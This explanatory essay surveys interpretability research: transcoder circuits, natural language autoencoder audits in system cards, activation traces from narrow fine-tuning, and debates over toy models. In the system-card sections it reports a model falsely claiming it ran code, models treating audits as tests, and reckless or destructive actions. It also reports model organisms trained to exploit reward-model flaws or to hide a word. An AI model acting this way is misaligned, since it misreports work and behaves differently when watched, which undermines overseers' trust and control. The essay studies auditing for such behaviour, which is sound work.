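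The graphs also can't show why the model attended to particular words, only what information moved between them, because they take the attention patterns as given. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Each graph covers a single prompt, so a collection of clear graphs doesn't describe the model as a whole.

Interventions can test the graph, but the method guarantees some of the results. The researchers held features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer had to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

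Other groups have applied the method to open models and, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring such models, reproduced many of the original findings. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried it on the GPT-2 circuit that completes date ranges. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons there that favour years later than the starting year. Among the 589,824 features in its transcoder, Goodfire also found some that respond to larger numbers, including one that responded to a later date even when it was written in Roman numerals.

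Some of these features behaved differently from the neurons. The most influential one for the answer "18" generally promoted large years regardless of the starting year, so it could support 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Either the use of a single prompt or the transcoder could explain the different behavior. Either way, the method found relevant parts of a known mechanism, but those parts had different roles from the neurons.

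### How a transcoder can skip a step

A toy network has since exposed a more specific weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so that they knew the right answer. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), one of the goals Kashtan and Alon had used to evolve circuits. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

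e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1. If they match, both are 0. The same goes for c and d. The second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network thus takes two steps, and removing the second-layer neuron makes it impossible to get the answer.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but when the penalty for using many features was high enough, it used none in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the final result directly. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the network goes from input to answer in one step.

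The training penalty favors having an early feature write to more layers over activating a new feature later. Each feature's penalty depends on the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors it writes. A feature that writes vectors of length 1 to four layers therefore has a penalty of √4 = 2, whereas four equally active features that each write one such vector to a single layer have a total penalty of 4. Writing to several layers was meant to save space when those layers build up the same thing, but it can also replace a real sequence of steps.

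#### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, did not show this imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the answer in cross-layer graphs, while in per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily through the model.

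The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma completes a memorised software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with features for "sell". Pushing against the general features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had no such general features and suggested pure memorisation.

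Nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, so the per-layer account could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge this and add that a lookup table may be impractical when a network has far more than 16 possible inputs. A commenter trained transcoders for Qwen 3 with a version of the penalty the researchers had proposed as a fix and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, which leaves some doubt about whether the penalty explains the imbalance in real models.

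Another commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on values other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently. That difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model reasons or recalls, but the commenter's test is more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

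The bias hides real steps, so it gives no reason to doubt an intermediate step that appears in one of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs and passes a test in the original model, as Texas did. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because a transcoder could produce that kind of shortcut even if the original model doesn't have it.

This is a good example of what researchers can learn by practicing on a toy network. They could hardly have established the error in Claude, because they have no independent record of its steps. But studying the toy network can't show them how often the error occurs in Claude.

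### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports how Anthropic tested the models before release. It uses interpretability to check for motives or beliefs that do not appear in the models' visible text. Anthropic relied on text descriptions of activations for these checks, not on circuits.

The descriptions came from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a passage of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

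An investigator based on Claude applied this tool to transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In one, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The descriptions at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In another transcript, the model responded well to a user who had become dependent on it. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the conversation as a graded exercise, though nothing in it mentioned a test. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns the investigator found indicated significant misalignment.

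Anthropic had drawn a similar kind of conclusion in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5. It reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity represented these actions as transgressive while it was taking them.

By November, developers were also using internal evidence to judge their own safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found that the internal descriptions treated the situation as a test and connected this to a concrete choice. The shares were 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to discount the test results.

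#### Whether the descriptions are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward these descriptions for being faithful. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods. The method starts from Claude's guesses about what an activation might mean. But when *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these with entirely implausible guesses for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the trained autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as before, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true.

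The descriptions are most convincing when they lead to something researchers can confirm separately. In the browser game transcript, the missing code tools already showed the claim was false. In a more useful example from Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

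These uses draw little on the explanation of modular addition. Researchers can learn from them what information an activation may contain, but not how the model computed it or which later parts use it. They show that interpretability can help with a frontier model, but they don't show whether anyone can reverse engineer one.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

To test an auditing tool, researchers need models with a known secret. They often make these models, called model organisms, by fine-tuning an ordinary model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such models can be much easier to audit than a model with more varied training.

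The researchers examined 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. Another six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had come to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers.

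The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference

δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

where hⱼ is the activation at position j in a middle layer. They then interpreted δ̄ⱼ in two ways. One method translated it into related words. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. The other method added the difference, suitably scaled, to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model produced something like a baking manual.

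To test how much this reveals, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. Other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Some agents could also send a limited number of further prompts to both versions of the model. Another language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad topic or purpose, and higher grades required details.

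| Information given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent given the differences did much better than one without them, even though the first could not question the models and the second had 50 prompts. The advantage wasn't universal, since the models in the word game revealed the game when asked.

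#### Why the trace is so strong

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. To test this, they restored the fine-tuned model's activations to their original values along the direction δ̄ only. The loss on the fine-tuning data went up in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text it went down in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the constant signal was interfering. The result for Gemma on web text was unclear, because restoring activations along other directions did about as much harm.

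The remedy also fits this explanation. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning examples about false facts and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary text. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2. But the models sometimes learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, in which the trace had almost disappeared at the lowest ratio. Some of the improvement in that model may therefore have come from its learning less.

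Broader fine-tuning left a much weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. The trace was fainter in vision-language models trained on a specialised subject, and there was little or no readable trace in models trained for general conversation. The narrow trace remained readable even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its conversational training, so that the comparison included the effects of both kinds of training.

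#### What this means for tests of auditing tools

When a tool correctly reports that a test model has learned false facts about cakes, it may have found the mechanism that produces the false answers, or it may have detected a signal about cakes that is present on every input. Only the first ability would help with an unwanted goal that a model acquired gradually through training on many subjects. A benchmark built from narrowly fine-tuned models can't show which ability a tool has. It may also exaggerate the advantage of examining activations over questioning the model, because the constant signal is easy to see in the activations but often hard to notice in the answers.

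The concern applies to any method tested in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them. This is encouraging, but the advantage might not be the same size for a model that became misaligned unintentionally.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model with an implanted goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. One feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues tested, but in only one when the same text appeared without the dialogue format. When writing poems, the model tended to add a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features connected with the flaws reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

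This always-active feature resembles the traces that Minder and colleagues found, and it could be partly a product of how the model was built. But the feature depended on the dialogue format, while those traces appeared on plain web text. The graphs also showed more than this constant signal. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, stronger routes to the answer bypassed the features for the reward model's flaws. The researchers had directly rewarded recommending chocolate in training, and the model seemed to have learned it partly as a reflex separate from those features.

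### The debate over toy evidence

In a series of essays in 2023, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that mechanistic interpretability relied too heavily on toy problems and selected examples. On a simple task, a researcher can think of a plausible mechanism and look for it. That becomes much harder as behaviour gets more complicated, so success on simple tasks is weak evidence that a method will scale. Casper wanted researchers to compete on practical jobs, such as finding flaws planted in a network.

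The dispute over group multiplication somewhat supports his view. If researchers can be wrong about networks this small, a convincing explanation of a frontier model deserves more suspicion.

Casper also challenged researchers to recover the hidden rules he had used to label the training data of two small networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions to both that year. Their solutions answer part of his objection, because they had to discover rules that someone else had chosen, but they don't address the part about scale.

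In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued that large models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that there may be no explanation of how one works that is short enough for a person to grasp. In their view, years of mechanistic interpretability research had produced few practical results, and researchers should instead study a model's representations as a whole. If they are right, modular addition is a poor guide to large models because it has a short description.

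One reply is that a partial explanation can still be useful. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento without understanding most of the model. This reply works for particular questions about particular prompts. It is weaker for someone who wants assurance that a model has no hidden goal, since the goal might be in the part that nobody has explained. The text descriptions in Anthropic's system cards are closer to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to circuit analysis.

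Some defenders of toy models make a more modest claim. In the forum exchange with Olah, a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that researchers should by default choose a set of inputs, train a model on them and interpret that model. He doubted that people learned much more from studying the indirect-object task in GPT-2 than they would have from a small network trained on the same sentences, since the task is marginal to what GPT-2 learned. But he accepted that some questions require the real model. For example, explaining why a model behaves strangely on a few inputs probably requires knowing how it behaves on the rest.

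#### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and it made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December the team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would put less effort into complete reverse engineering and more into specific safety problems, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result.

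Researchers can still study small models under this approach, but a neat explanation of a toy network would count as progress mainly if it led to a method that beat simpler ones on a problem that matters in real systems.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defended the older ambition the same month. He argued that real understanding lets researchers diagnose failures they had not thought to test for, and that small circuits give them a way to tell whether their understanding is improving. The bracket-counting circuit from his work correctly predicted errors in the full model, but *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found that the same general method can produce readable circuits that the full model doesn't use.

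Measurable tasks are a sensible response to that problem, because a method can fail them even if its explanations look attractive. Minder and colleagues, advised by Nanda, showed that these tasks have their own weakness if the test models come from narrow fine-tuning. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour, but say they can't be sure this removes every artefact.
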